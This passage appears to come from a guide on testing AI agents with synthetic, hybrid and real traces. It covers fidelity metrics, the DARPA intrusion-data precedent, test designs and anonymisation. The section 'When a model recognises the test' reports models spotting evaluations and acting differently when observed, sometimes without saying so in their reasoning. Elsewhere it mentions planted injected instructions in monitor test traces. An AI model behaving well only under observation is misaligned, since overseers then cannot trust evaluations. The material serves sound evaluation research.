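A shop that uses invented traces, whether for privacy or to cover rare requests, has to find out how much they differ from real ones. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure for this in *SynAE*. The tester supplies a set of real traces and a set of synthetic ones, and can add a few agents to run on both. The procedure measures three properties:

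- Validity is whether the tool calls and final output in a trace accomplish what the user asked for.
- Fidelity is how closely the synthetic set resembles the real one.
- Diversity is how much the traces in a set differ from each other.

Scoring well on one property doesn't guarantee the others. A trace can look like a typical conversation with Mei Davis but be invalid because the agent returns the office chair instead of the bottle. A varied set of correct flight bookings has little fidelity to a shop's real traces. If nearly all of a shop's real requests are simple returns, a faithful synthetic set will have little diversity.

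A tester can check validity with rules, such as the structural audits and database comparisons described earlier. Where there are no rules, a language model judges whether each trace accomplishes the task, with partial success counting as "no". Wang and colleagues used the small model Mistral 7B for this and compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 synthetic traces. Cohen's kappa was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to compare two sets of traces, but too low to trust the verdict on a single trace.

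### Which tools appear, and in what order

Suppose a shop's agent has only three tools, and two synthetic sets use them as follows:

| Tool | Real traces | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Find a customer | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Submit a return | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The total variation distance between two sets of shares *p* and *q* is half the sum of the differences:

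*d* = ½ × Σ |*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>|.

For set A, this is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, so 20% of the calls would have to go to a different tool for the shares to match. Set B is also at a distance of 0.2, but it contains every tool. Set A has no calls that submit a return, so a test based on it can't show whether the agent handles returns. Besides calculating the distance, a tester should therefore list the tools that appear in only one of the sets being compared.

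Tool shares also ignore order. A set in which the agent submits each return before looking up the order could have exactly the right shares. The procedure therefore compares which tool comes next, given the calls just before it:

*D* = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *w*(*h*) × *d*(*p*(· | *h*), *q*(· | *h*)).

Here *h* is a sequence of one or two calls, *w*(*h*) is its weight in the real data, and *d* is the total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions of the next tool called. (The paper defines the weight as a count, but its results lie between 0 and 1, as they would if the weights were shares.) Suppose that after looking up an order, the agent submits a return 60% of the time in real traces and 90% of the time in synthetic ones, and otherwise looks up something else. The distance is 0.3. If half of all next calls in the real data follow an order lookup, this adds 0.15 to *D*.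 When a real sequence never occurs in the synthetic set, *d* is undefined and the tester has to choose a value. The maximum of 1 is the cautious choice.

### Nearness and variety

Two customers can ask for the same thing in different words, so comparing texts requires a measure of meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Nearest-neighbour precision is the share of synthetic traces that lie near a real one, and recall is the share of real traces that lie near a synthetic one. A trace is near another if it is no farther away than that other trace's *k*-th nearest neighbour in its own set, so the threshold adapts to how spread out the traces are. Low precision means the generator is producing traces unlike any real ones, and low recall means it is leaving out some kinds of real request, such as a complaint from a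 customer who writes only that the thing she bought last month leaks.

For diversity, the procedure uses the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different traces a set contains. The tester calculates the similarity of every pair among *m* traces, divides the resulting table by *m*, and finds its eigenvalues λ<sub>*i*</sub>. The score is

*V* = exp(−Σ λ<sub>*i*</sub> × log λ<sub>*i*</sub>).

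*V* is 1 if all the traces are identical and *m* if no two have anything in common. For tool calls, the similarity of two sequences is 1 − *d*/*L*, where *d* is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other and *L* is the length of the longer one. "Find customer, look up order, return" and "find customer, look up order, exchange" differ in one call out of three, so their similarity is 2/3. For these two traces, the eigenvalues are 5/6 and 1/6, and *V* is about 1.57.

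A higher Vendi score isn't always an improvement, because mistakes add variety too. The study's T1 set has 225 conversations in which an agent recommends tourist attractions. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote new tool calls for nearly the same requests, the Vendi score for tool calls rose from 2.9 to 6.7. The requests were no more varied, so the increase must have come from how the model answered them.

### Whether agents get the same results

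The most direct comparison is to run the same agents on both sets. If agent *j* succeeds on a share *s*<sub>*j*</sub> of the real tasks and *s*′<sub>*j*</sub> of the synthetic ones, the task difficulty difference for *h* agents is

TDD = (1/*h*) × Σ |*s*<sub>*j*</sub> − *s*′<sub>*j*</sub>|.

The procedure also calculates Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both sets put the agents in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. (The paper calls this "ranking divergence", although a higher value means closer agreement.)

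Wang and colleagues used NVIDIA's data generator NeMo and a small Nemotron model to imitate T1 at two temperatures. Three agents then attempted all the tasks:

| Agent | Real tasks | Synthetic, temperature 0.1 | Synthetic, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 63.6% | 56.4% | 32.0% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 29.7% |

The difficulty difference averages about 13 points at the lower temperature and 32 at the higher one. Agent 1 lowers both averages because it never fails. Without it, they are 19 and 49 points. A developer who used the higher-temperature set to choose between agents 2 and 3 would slightly prefer agent 2, which is 32 points worse on the real tasks.

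The other measures did not reflect this. At the higher temperature, the share of valid outputs was higher (82.0% against 76.4%), as were precision (0.237 against 0.209) and recall (0.302 against 0.271), and the distance for the next tool was smaller (0.482 against 0.551). The set that looked slightly more like the real data therefore gave much less accurate results. Agent 1's scores are also odd because, if they refer to outputs, it matched every reference answer even though the judge had rejected about a fifth of them.

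### Deliberate damage and a repair

To test whether the measures detect known faults, Wang and colleagues damaged three existing test sets in controlled ways. In one experiment, they hid words in the instructions and had a language model fill the gaps. With 90% of the words in T1 hidden, precision for the final outputs fell from 1 to 0.24, while the Vendi score for instructions rose from 9.8 to 25.0. In another, they filled the whole set with copies of one conversation. Precision stayed at 0.99, but recall fell to 0.004, or one conversation in 225. When they replaced correct tool calls or outputs with wrong ones, the validity rate fell roughly in proportion.

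These experiments show that the measures respond to damage, but not what value is good enough for a particular purpose. One control result also looks wrong. On BFCL, a set of 200 tasks such as file operations and travel booking, the version with no hidden words matches the original exactly in instructions and tool use, so its difficulty difference should be close to zero. The paper reports 14.6 points, which is larger than for any set with duplicated conversations.

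The paper also works through a repair. The researchers removed 90% of the T1 conversations about four kinds of attraction, including sport and food, to imitate a company with lopsided data. They then tried to restore the balance and summarised each property as an average between 0 and 1:

| Data | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Relabelled | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
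| NeMo with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| NeMo with Nemotron | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

Relabelling changed the attraction type in a request, for example from art to sport. But the agent in the trace might still ask whether the user preferred museums or concerts, and the tool calls no longer matched the request. A shop would have the same problem if it changed "bottle" to "lamp" in Mei Davis's message but left the order unchanged. Generating whole conversations avoided this mismatch. With GPT-4o mini, their diversity came close to that of the full T1 set, which was 0.72.

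The lopsided data has a perfect fidelity score of 1.00, so it must be the standard of comparison. Even a perfect repair would therefore lower the score, because adding the missing sports conversations makes the set less like the lopsided data. The researchers had the full T1 set and could have checked whether agents succeeded equally often on it and on the repaired set, but the case study doesn't report this comparison. It shows that the repaired set is more varied, but not that it predicts results on the full set any better.

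The rankings are also weak evidence. All three agents are small (1 to 8 billion parameters). Three agents can be ranked in only six orders, so a random order would give a correlation of 0.5 or more half the time. In most of the damage experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the synthetic reference answers and was also one of the three agents, so it was partly scored against its own answers.

The "real" data in all these experiments comes from published benchmarks, which are tidier than a company's logs. A shop can avoid both problems by using its own traces and the agents it is considering. The model calls cost under $5 per set with GPT-5.4 mini, by the researchers' estimate. The procedure doesn't measure privacy, so an exact copy of the real conversations would get perfect fidelity even though it would expose every customer in them.

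### Traces that look real to people

Testers can also ask people whether synthetic traces look real. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 generated traces for testing monitors that judge whether an agent acted safely. The generator chooses a risk, a type of failure and a type of harm, then picks tools from a pool of 2,084, many adapted from public services. A language model writes the user's messages, the tool calls and the replies. Many traces come in safe and unsafe versions built on the same outline, so it is harder for a monitor to succeed by judging the topic alone. Five of the researchers reviewed the whole set. They changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts but corrected 165 of the more detailed labels.

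Three graduate students each rated 50 generated traces for realism from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.09. This is encouraging, but the study reports no ratings of real traces, so we can't tell whether the students would have rated those higher. The students also disagreed about what was realistic. One gave the tool definitions the highest marks (4.44), and another gave them the lowest (3.90).

In two of the printed examples, the tool's reply contains a planted instruction in a field named `_injected_instruction`, a label no attacker would add. The printed examples are shortened, but if the field is also in the data, a monitor could learn to look for its name.

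Better evidence comes from training a model on the synthetic traces and testing it on other data. Li and colleagues generated 2,000 more traces and used them to train Qwen3.5-4B. Its accuracy on R-Judge, a set of 564 traces that they describe as records of real agent interactions, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, or about 37 more correct verdicts. Something in the synthetic traces evidently carries over to R-Judge, but without a comparison model trained on other data, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from realistic risks and how much from practice at giving verdicts.

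Even if training on the traces improved a model greatly, that wouldn't show that they work as a test. Training data is useful if it teaches a pattern, whereas a test set also has to score and rank systems correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% on R-Judge and 69.0% on ATBench, while AgentDoG, a small model trained to monitor agents, scored 91.8% and 64.0%. A developer choosing the higher scorer would pick AgentDoG using R-Judge but GPT-5.2 using ATBench. Li and colleagues attribute ATBench's greater difficulty to its longer traces, wider range of tools and delayed risks. They also warn that the distribution of their traces "should not be treated as identical to deployed agent traces".

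*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) found the opposite difference in difficulty. The study covered reading comprehension, not agents, but it compared people's judgement of test questions directly with models' results. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new versions of two human-written test sets, CondaQA (understanding of negation) and DROP (reasoning about quantities). Sixteen language researchers then compared human and generated material without knowing which was which. For most types of question and edit, they preferred the generated version more often, probably because it was simpler and followed the instructions more closely.

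The generated questions were also easier on DROP, where all five models scored 17 to 24 points higher than on the human questions. On CondaQA, the models' ranking changed, with a rank correlation of about −0.36 between the two versions. Llama 3.3 70B came first on groups of related human questions, with 51.2% of groups fully correct, and last on the generated groups, with 36.4%. But judging by the percentages, the sets appear to contain only 43 and 44 groups, so chance could explain much of the reordering. The DROP result is more convincing because all five models' scores rose.

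Machine authorship may not explain the whole difference. DROP's human question writers had to write questions that an older model couldn't answer, but GPT-4 Turbo didn't have to meet that condition. Gill and colleagues also removed generated questions whose answers human readers disagreed about, which probably excluded some of the hardest. Developers of agent tests also remove ambiguous tasks, as in τ-bench, which could make their generated cases easier too.

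People who rate realism judge whether each trace could have happened, but an agent's success rate also depends on how often each situation occurs across the whole set. If every synthetic customer gives her order number in the first message, each conversation is plausible, but the set leaves out customers who don't have the number. Conversely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a low User-Sim Index as a simulated customer but predicted success rates well. Ratings help find absurd traces, but only running agents on both the synthetic and real sets shows whether the results agree.

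### When a model recognises the test

Unrealistic details can also affect results by revealing to the agent that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Suppose an agent skips the customer's confirmation in 2% of the runs it judges to be tests and 10% of the runs it judges to be real. If it recognises 80% of test runs as tests, the measured skip rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the skip rate in use is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%, more than twice the measured rate.

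OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post, the research organisation METR made this awareness the main concern in its review of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. METR reasoned that staged temptations are less informative if the model can tell they are staged. The post also describes evidence from inside Mythos, a later Anthropic model, that it recognised tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. Counting how often models mention being tested could therefore understate how often they recognise it.

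It is difficult to measure how looking like a test affects a model's behaviour, because making a test look less like one can also change the task. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite 371 role-play prompts to resemble real use. They scored seven rewrites of each prompt with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and kept the one it rated most like deployment. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

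The printed examples suggest another explanation, which is that the rewriting changed the task. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to avoid blame, and the manager asks why a deadline was missed. Claude Opus 4.1 invents technical problems, as the role invites it to. In the rewrite, a user says that he missed a deadline and asks what to tell his manager, and the model advises him to be honest. The model went from inventing an excuse for a character to advising a person, so it could answer differently without having recognised a test. The rewriting also had limited success, since only 26.4% of the new prompts passed the probe's threshold for deployment, up from 14.8%. The results also don't support the claim by Xiong and colleagues that benchmark scores are optimistic, because the models were more honest with the rewritten prompts.

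The probe may be responding to a prompt's format rather than to whether the prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open models it examined. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that benchmark prompts usually have a distinctive layout that a probe could pick up. The second paper's experiments cover only linear probes on one model with 8 billion parameters.

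A model that recognises a test may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference in compliance of more than 1%, and another in which saying that a situation was a test had little effect on behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Models also appear more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability, so a shop should worry more about its tests of hidden instructions and unauthorised refunds than about its tests of ordinary returns.

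OpenAI's *Deployment simulation* lists a weakness of many traditional evaluations, which is that models can recognise them as tests. Using real conversations is one remedy. The company's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when researchers replayed production conversations, models showed signs of test awareness about as often as in real use.

A shop can test whether telltale details in its synthetic traces affect the agent's behaviour by running each case in two versions. Both have the same request, tools and correct outcome, but the second replaces an order number such as `TEST-001` with an ordinary one, and an address at example.com with a plausible one that the shop controls. If the agent skips confirmation more often in the realistic version, the telltale details were influencing the original result. If there is no difference, the agent may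 be ignoring those details, or it may still recognise both versions as tests.

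## Building test sets that mix real and synthetic traces

A hybrid test set combines synthetic traces with real or semi-synthetic ones. Semi-synthetic traces are partly recorded from real use and partly generated or altered. Real traces add variation that a generator's author didn't think of, while synthetic ones keep some of the labels exact. Network security researchers combined real and synthetic data more than 20 years ago, after finding that detectors could do well on simulated data for the wrong reasons.

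### The precedent in network security

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a computer network for attacks, for DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second comparison. A test network resembling a small government site produced three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack. The laboratory simulated the ordinary traffic as well as the attacks because real traffic can contain private email and passwords. It took the mix of protocols and the hourly traffic rates from a real Air Force network, and added deliberate errors.

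In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that nobody had shown the simulated traffic to be realistic. The laboratory said the traffic resembled months of samples from Air Force bases, but it published almost none of the supporting statistics. He warned that developers would tune detectors to the data and then expect too much of them in use. He also quoted a researcher who had done early work on finding words in recorded speech and had seen the results of comparisons change whenever the test collection changed, until the collection became much larger.

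Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, tested the data with a detector that "could not possibly work". It read one byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if the byte had a value that never occurred in training. The best version, which read the third byte of the sender's address, found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in 1999 had found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal number of hours of traffic from their department's web server, and the same detector found no attacks.

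A count of the different values in each kind of traffic explains the collapse:

| Feature | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside computers opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Names of browsers and other web clients | 5 | 807 |
| Values of a packet's "time to live" counter | 9 | 177 |
| Versions of the SSH remote login program | 1 | 32 |

The real sample was larger and newer, which explains some of the difference. But half of the simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, while 53% of the real ones appeared only in the second half. A detector trained on 29 addresses treats every new visitor as suspicious, although a public website gets new visitors all the time. Another detector found many attacks because their "time to live" counter was one lower than in ordinary traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this is because the laboratory generated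 the attacks on a different machine. Test developers make the same mistake with agents if one model writes the correct traces and another writes the faulty ones.

To mix the traffic, Mahoney and Chan changed the timestamps so that their web server appeared to be part of the simulated network, and kept the labelled attacks. If a feature takes *r*<sub>S</sub> different values in the simulation and *r*<sub>R</sub> in real traffic, the number in the mixture, *r*<sub>M</sub>, satisfies

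max(*r*<sub>S</sub>, *r*<sub>R</sub>) ≤ *r*<sub>M</sub> ≤ *r*<sub>S</sub> + *r*<sub>R</sub>.

Where the simulation has far fewer values than real traffic, as with addresses, the mixture is therefore about as varied as the real traffic. Mixing doesn't make a type of simulated traffic more realistic if the real sample contains none of that type. The department's server received no connections through telnet, an old remote login service, so the simulated telnet traffic stayed as artificial as before.

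The mixture also changed the results of more serious detectors. With 100 false alarms allowed, LERAD, which learns rules about connections, found 87 attacks in the simulated data and 30 in one of the mixtures. Mahoney and Chan judged whether the feature behind each detection was plausibly related to the attack, using criteria they call somewhat subjective. Implausible detections fell from 38 to 5, but plausible ones also fell, from 49 to 25. The real traffic removed most of the artefacts but also made genuine detection harder, as it would in use.

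Adding real data also made the labels less certain. The researchers manually found 33 suspicious requests to their web server, and the scorer would have counted any alarm about them as false. All the labelled attacks were simulated, so a detector could also score well by learning to recognise simulated traffic. The researchers guarded against this by changing detectors whose rules could have depended on simulated data alone. The harmless simulated traffic they left in also helped, because it meant that not all simulated traffic was an attack. An agent test has the same weakness if all its faulty traces are synthetic and all its sound ones are real, so each source should supply both kinds of trace.

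### Five designs, from least to most realistic

| Design | Labels that stay exact | Variation gained | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cases drawn at real frequencies | All of them | Realistic proportions of the listed conditions | Cases within a condition are too alike |
| Real requests in a synthetic environment | Database states, breaches of written rules | Customers' wording, omissions and mistakes | Invented records make a request easier or impossible |
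| Recorded traces with planted faults | Position and kind of each planted fault | Realistic steps around the fault | Other errors in the trace have no label |
| Recorded conversations replayed with a new agent | What the customer and the tools originally replied | Real customers' behaviour over several turns | Replies stop fitting when the agent acts differently |
| Live use with review | Database states, breaches of written rules | Whatever happens during the trial | Reviewers miss errors, and rare conditions may not occur |

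The DARPA data used the first design. It had realistic proportions of each protocol, but the traffic within each was far too regular. In the deployment formula, sampling at real frequencies corrects the weights *p*(*c*) but not the success rates *s*(*c*).

The weights also have to be right for combinations of conditions. Suppose that 30% of a shop's return requests omit a detail, and 20% concern orders with several similar items. A generator that draws the two independently will combine them in 6% of cases, but they might occur together in 12% of the requests in the shop's logs. If the agent succeeds on 40% of the cases with both conditions and 85% of all others, its overall rate is 82.3% with the generator's mix and 79.6% with the real one. A shop that requires 80% would wrongly approve the agent based on the generated cases, even though each condition had the right frequency on its own.

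Real traces can supply rules as well as frequencies. In *TRACESYNTH*, Sehgal, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic records of operating-system events for use at Ciena, a telecommunications company whose privacy policies prevent it from pooling large sets of customers' traces. A program learned from real traces which events can follow each other, how much time passes between them, and which values occur with each event. It then repaired synthetic traces that broke these rules, which improved their quality by up to 4.3%. A shop could apply the same idea to orders and refunds. However, a sequence missing from the real traces may be rare rather than impossible, so the repair could delete the unusual cases the tester most wants to keep.

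### Real requests and copied environments

In the second design, the tester runs a new agent on a customer's real message in a simulated shop. The shop's database has to contain whatever the message refers to. If a customer writes that she wants to return "the bottle", the tester has to decide how many bottles to put in her simulated order. Including only one removes any ambiguity, while including two may create ambiguity that she never faced. The tester should therefore copy the structure of the real order, including the number of items, dates and statuses, and replace only the details that identify her. People can usually tell what she wanted by reading the rest of the recorded conversation.

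*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft built six imitation applications, including an email client, a calendar and a marketplace, to train models that operate a web browser. Researchers first recorded people using an application of each kind. From these recordings, a coding agent wrote a specification and then a working copy with its own database and invented contents. The first version typically had nonworking buttons and unhandled edge cases, so people reviewed it and the agent corrected it, usually three to five times. A language model with access to the database then proposed tasks. Because nothing in the copies is live, agents can send emails and complete purchases, which would be unsafe on a real site.

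To check a task that changes data, a program compares the database before and after, row by row, and a language model decides whether the differences match the intended change. The program lists the changed rows exactly, but the model's verdict can be wrong, so people would need to check a sample of the verdicts in a test set built this way. For tasks that only look up data, the pipeline prepares an answer or a database query in advance.

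The recordings give these environments realistic screens and paths through them, but the tasks, users and data are synthetic. A copy counts as finished once it behaves like the original along the recorded paths. An agent that takes a valid route nobody recorded might fail because that part of the copy is missing, so a person should retry surprising failures.

Labels don't always transfer from one environment to another. Awadallah and colleagues vary whether the user has authorised the final step, given all the task details, and given all the personal information. Each of the eight combinations has an expected behaviour. If the user has done all three, the agent should submit without pausing. In the τ-bench shop, that would break the rule that the customer must confirm the details first.

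*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) combined recorded runs with synthetic tools to test a program, also called TRACER, that uses past successful runs to choose which tools an agent sees at each step. The researchers pooled retail and telecom tasks from τ²-Bench, then invented similar tools and conversations until the agent had 128 tools to choose from. An added tool might do the job as well as the recorded call, which would make the old label wrong, so the researchers used language models to check whether tools could substitute for each other. In one of these checks, 632 of 636 retail turns passed, but only 245 of 325 telecom turns did.

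A further check compared the synthetic conversations with the "real" originals, which came from a public leaderboard on which a language model plays the customer. In the printed pair, that customer opens by asking the agent to guess a famous poem. A language model picked the synthetic conversation as human-written in 57.0% of retail pairs and 68.9% of telecom pairs. Three colleagues who were told that a person had written exactly one of the two picked the synthetic one in 40 of the 59 pairs they could decide. The study shows that the new conversations sound more natural than an older simulation, but it didn't compare them with real customers' messages.

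### Planting faults in recorded runs

In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted errors in runs of multi-agent systems. They began with mathematics, programming and other tasks that a system had solved correctly. A language model then altered what selected agents read or replaced what they wrote, to introduce errors of 14 kinds, such as skipping a check or withholding information from another agent. The list of errors came from earlier research on more than 150 natural failures. Kong and colleagues kept only the runs that now failed, which left 9,533 traces with an average of 2.6 planted errors each.

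The labels are good but not perfect. Three experts classified 100 of the traces without seeing the labels. Their agreement was 0.85 with each other and 0.81 with the planted labels, where 1 is perfect. But a label lists every error planted in the trace, and only one of them may have caused the failure. Keeping only failed runs also leaves out errors that didn't cause a failure. In the system most resistant to interference, only 34.1% of attempts produced one. Every trace also starts from a task the system could solve, whereas many failures in real use probably occur on tasks that are too hard for it.

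To check realism, Kong and colleagues embedded the traces and measured the distance between the centres of the sets. The planted failures were 0.521 and 0.398 away from two sets of natural failures, which were 0.490 away from each other. They conclude that their data lies within the normal range of variation. That may be true of its subject matter, but a comparison of averages can miss a small, consistent sign that the failures were planted. For example, the "time to live" counter that exposed the DARPA attacks differed by only one.

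The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify which agents were at fault and compared it with OpenAI's o3, which had no such training. F1 combines the share of faulty agents a model finds with the share of flagged agents that are actually at fault.

| Model | F1 on planted errors | F1 on natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 35.8 | 49.9 |
| Qwen after training | 76.5 | 51.1 |
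| o3 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

Training raised the score by 41 points on planted errors and by about one point on natural ones. A developer who tested only on planted errors would find the trained model far better than o3, although o3 was slightly better on natural failures. With more training, the score on planted errors kept rising, while the score on natural failures peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. Kong and colleagues think the model had begun to learn the style of the synthetic data. Because they used this result to decide to stop at two passes, the natural failures are no longer a fully independent test of the model.

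Recorded runs also contain errors that nobody planted. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people labelled 148 recorded traces from research and programming tasks and found 841 errors, or 5.7 per trace. The researchers had encouraged some of these errors by adding restrictions to the programming agent's instructions. If a tester plants one fault in a trace like this, a monitor that correctly reports one of the other errors will be scored as raising a false alarm. The tester can avoid this by starting from runs that people have checked. It takes less work to score only whether the monitor finds the planted fault, and have people read a sample of its other reports. Language models were not a good substitute for human labellers in 2025, when the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at identifying both the kind and the location of the errors.

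### When a replayed conversation stops fitting

The simplest way to test a new agent on real conversations is to send it the customer's recorded messages in order. Suppose the old agent asked Mei Davis which bottle she meant, and she answered, "The steel one." If the new agent instead asks how she would like her refund, it still receives "The steel one," and the rest of the replay tests it on a conversation that no customer would have.

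The longer a conversation is, the more likely the new agent is to depart from the recording. If it departs with probability *q* at each step, the chance that it still matches the recording after *n* steps is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *q* is 10%, 73% of replays still match after three steps, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty. These replays are also a biased sample, because they are the conversations in which the new agent behaves like the old one. Stopping each replay at the first difference therefore concentrates testing on the behavior that has changed least.

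One response is to record the new agent's choice, then replace it with the old agent's action and continue. Kher and colleagues tested TRACER this way with GPT-5.4. Showing the model five selected tools instead of all 128 raised the share of correct choices from 57.2% to 61.9%. When they let the model continue from its own actions, the benefit disappeared. It completed 58.3% of tasks with TRACER, even at the most favourable number of tools, and 58.2% with all the tools. The share of steps that matched no recorded path rose from 12.7% to 36.7%, and TRACER works badly on such steps. However, the share of tasks that the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed when it ran freely was up to 15.2 percentage points higher with TRACER. Correcting the agent after every step shows how well it chooses the next action from a good position, but not whether it will finish the task.

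Another option is to stop after one new reply and judge only that reply. No later message has to fit the new reply, so the method suits behaviour that shows in a single step, such as refusing a forbidden refund or asking a necessary question. It also keeps the real customer's words up to that point, which helps prevent the agent from recognising the test, as in OpenAI's replays of production conversations.

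To test a whole task, the tester has to replace the recording with something that can respond to the agent. A saved copy of the database can answer lookups in any order, and working copies of the tools can carry out returns and exchanges. The customer is harder to replace, although Kantharuban and Mueller's method can turn the recording into instructions for a simulated customer. Once a run differs from the recording, it includes the errors of user simulation, so the tester should record where each run first differs and report the results before and after that point separately.

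### Live use with review

In live use, the agent serves real customers and people review what it does. The shop can limit the harm by making every refund wait for an employee's approval. A more cautious option is for the agent only to suggest actions while an employee handles the conversation. But then the customer is responding to the employee, so once the employee rejects a suggestion, the trial has the same problem as a replay.

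Safety restrictions also remove some cases from live data. When Awadallah and colleagues collected training runs on live websites, a program checked each question the agent asked its simulated user. If answering might have led to a purchase, a login or a message to a real person, the program stopped the run and discarded it. This sensible precaution left the live data without many of the steps where mistakes matter most, which is one reason the researchers built the imitation sites. A shop that sends every complicated return straight to an employee will likewise lack live data on how its agent handles such returns.

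Labels from human review can be wrong. An employee who approves hundreds of correct refunds may stop reading them closely, and an approval is then weak evidence that the refund was right. The shop can measure this by adding, for example, 20 deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, with the payment tool set to reject them. If employees approve four of them, they are missing about a fifth of errors like those. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision can also check a sample of ordinary returns.

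### Consent and the removal of personal details

Every design except the first uses customers' own conversations or records. Whether the shop needs their consent depends on the law where it operates and on what it told them when it collected the data. If it asks, the customers who agree may not be typical. Suppose 30% agree, and the agent succeeds with 80% of them but only 65% of the others. A test on the consenting customers' conversations would show 80%, while the rate across all customers is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 65% = 69.5%. Where the rules allow it, the shop can check whether the two groups differ by comparing aggregate figures, such as the average number of messages per conversation or the share of returns that end with an employee.

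Removing personal details can remove information that a test depends on. Mahoney and Chan couldn't use public collections of real network traffic because the publishers had removed the packet contents to protect privacy. Of LERAD's 25 plausible detections on mixed traffic, eight depended mainly on packet contents, including attacks hidden in requests to web and mail servers. Similarly, if a program replaces Mei Davis's name and zip code with "[REMOVED]" in an agent's trace, the agent can't look her up, and the marker may also reveal that the conversation is a test.

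Consistent replacement does less damage. The program substitutes an invented name, zip code and order number, and uses the same substitutes in every message, tool call, tool result and database record. It also has to preserve the relationships that determine the right answer:

- Prices must still add up to the order total.
- A card that belonged to the customer must still belong to her after the replacement.
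- All the dates in a conversation must move by the same number of days, or a return on day 29 could become one on day 31. Moving them by whole weeks also preserves weekends.

Even careful replacement can remove mistakes that customers made. If a customer misspelled her own name and the program inserts a correctly spelled substitute, the test no longer covers the misspelling. The program could copy the kind of error instead. If she swapped two letters in her name, it could swap two letters in the substitute. A customer can also be identifiable without any name or number, as when she explains that she bought the bottle for a particular race and describes the injury that kept her from running it. Rewriting that passage protects her but replaces her words with the rewriter's, so the tester should mark the trace as altered.

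The shop can measure how the replacement affects the agent's success rate. It runs the agent on a sample of conversations before and after the replacement, inside its own protected systems and with the same tools and scorer. If the success rate rises from 72% to 80%, the process is probably removing difficulties that real customers cause, and the shop should read the conversations whose results changed. If the rates match, the altered conversations are a reasonable substitute for the originals when testing this agent. They may still be unsafe to publish, because the test doesn't measure whether someone could recognise a customer.

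### A design for the product-return agent

Suppose the shop wants to estimate how often its agent will handle returns correctly, and to find dangerous failures before launch. It can afford 1,000 cases, divided as follows:

| Part | Cases | Share | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic returns at the limits of the policy | 200 | 20% | Final state, computed by a program |
| Real requests in a copy of the shop | 400 | 40% | Acceptable final states, agreed by two people who have read the original conversation |
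| Half of those requests again, with a planted tool fault | 200 | 20% | Position and kind of fault, plus acceptable final states adjusted for it |
| Recorded conversations, replayed up to one decision | 100 | 10% | Acceptable next actions, agreed by two people |
| Live returns, each awaiting an employee's approval | 100 | 10% | Database state, the employee's decision and a second reviewer's verdict |

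The synthetic cases cover returns on days 30 and 31, forbidden payment methods, and customers who want both a return and an exchange from one order. How often they occur doesn't matter, because each one checks a rule and any failure needs attention.

The 400 real requests are a random sample of the shop's returns, so they include about 280 clear requests and 120 unclear ones, with no need to generate any. If the agent succeeds on 78% of them, the 95% margin of error is about four points overall and roughly nine for the unclear requests alone. If two people label each request and each spends six minutes on it, labeling all 400 takes 80 hours. A shop with only 20 hours could label 100 requests, and the overall margin would double to about eight points.

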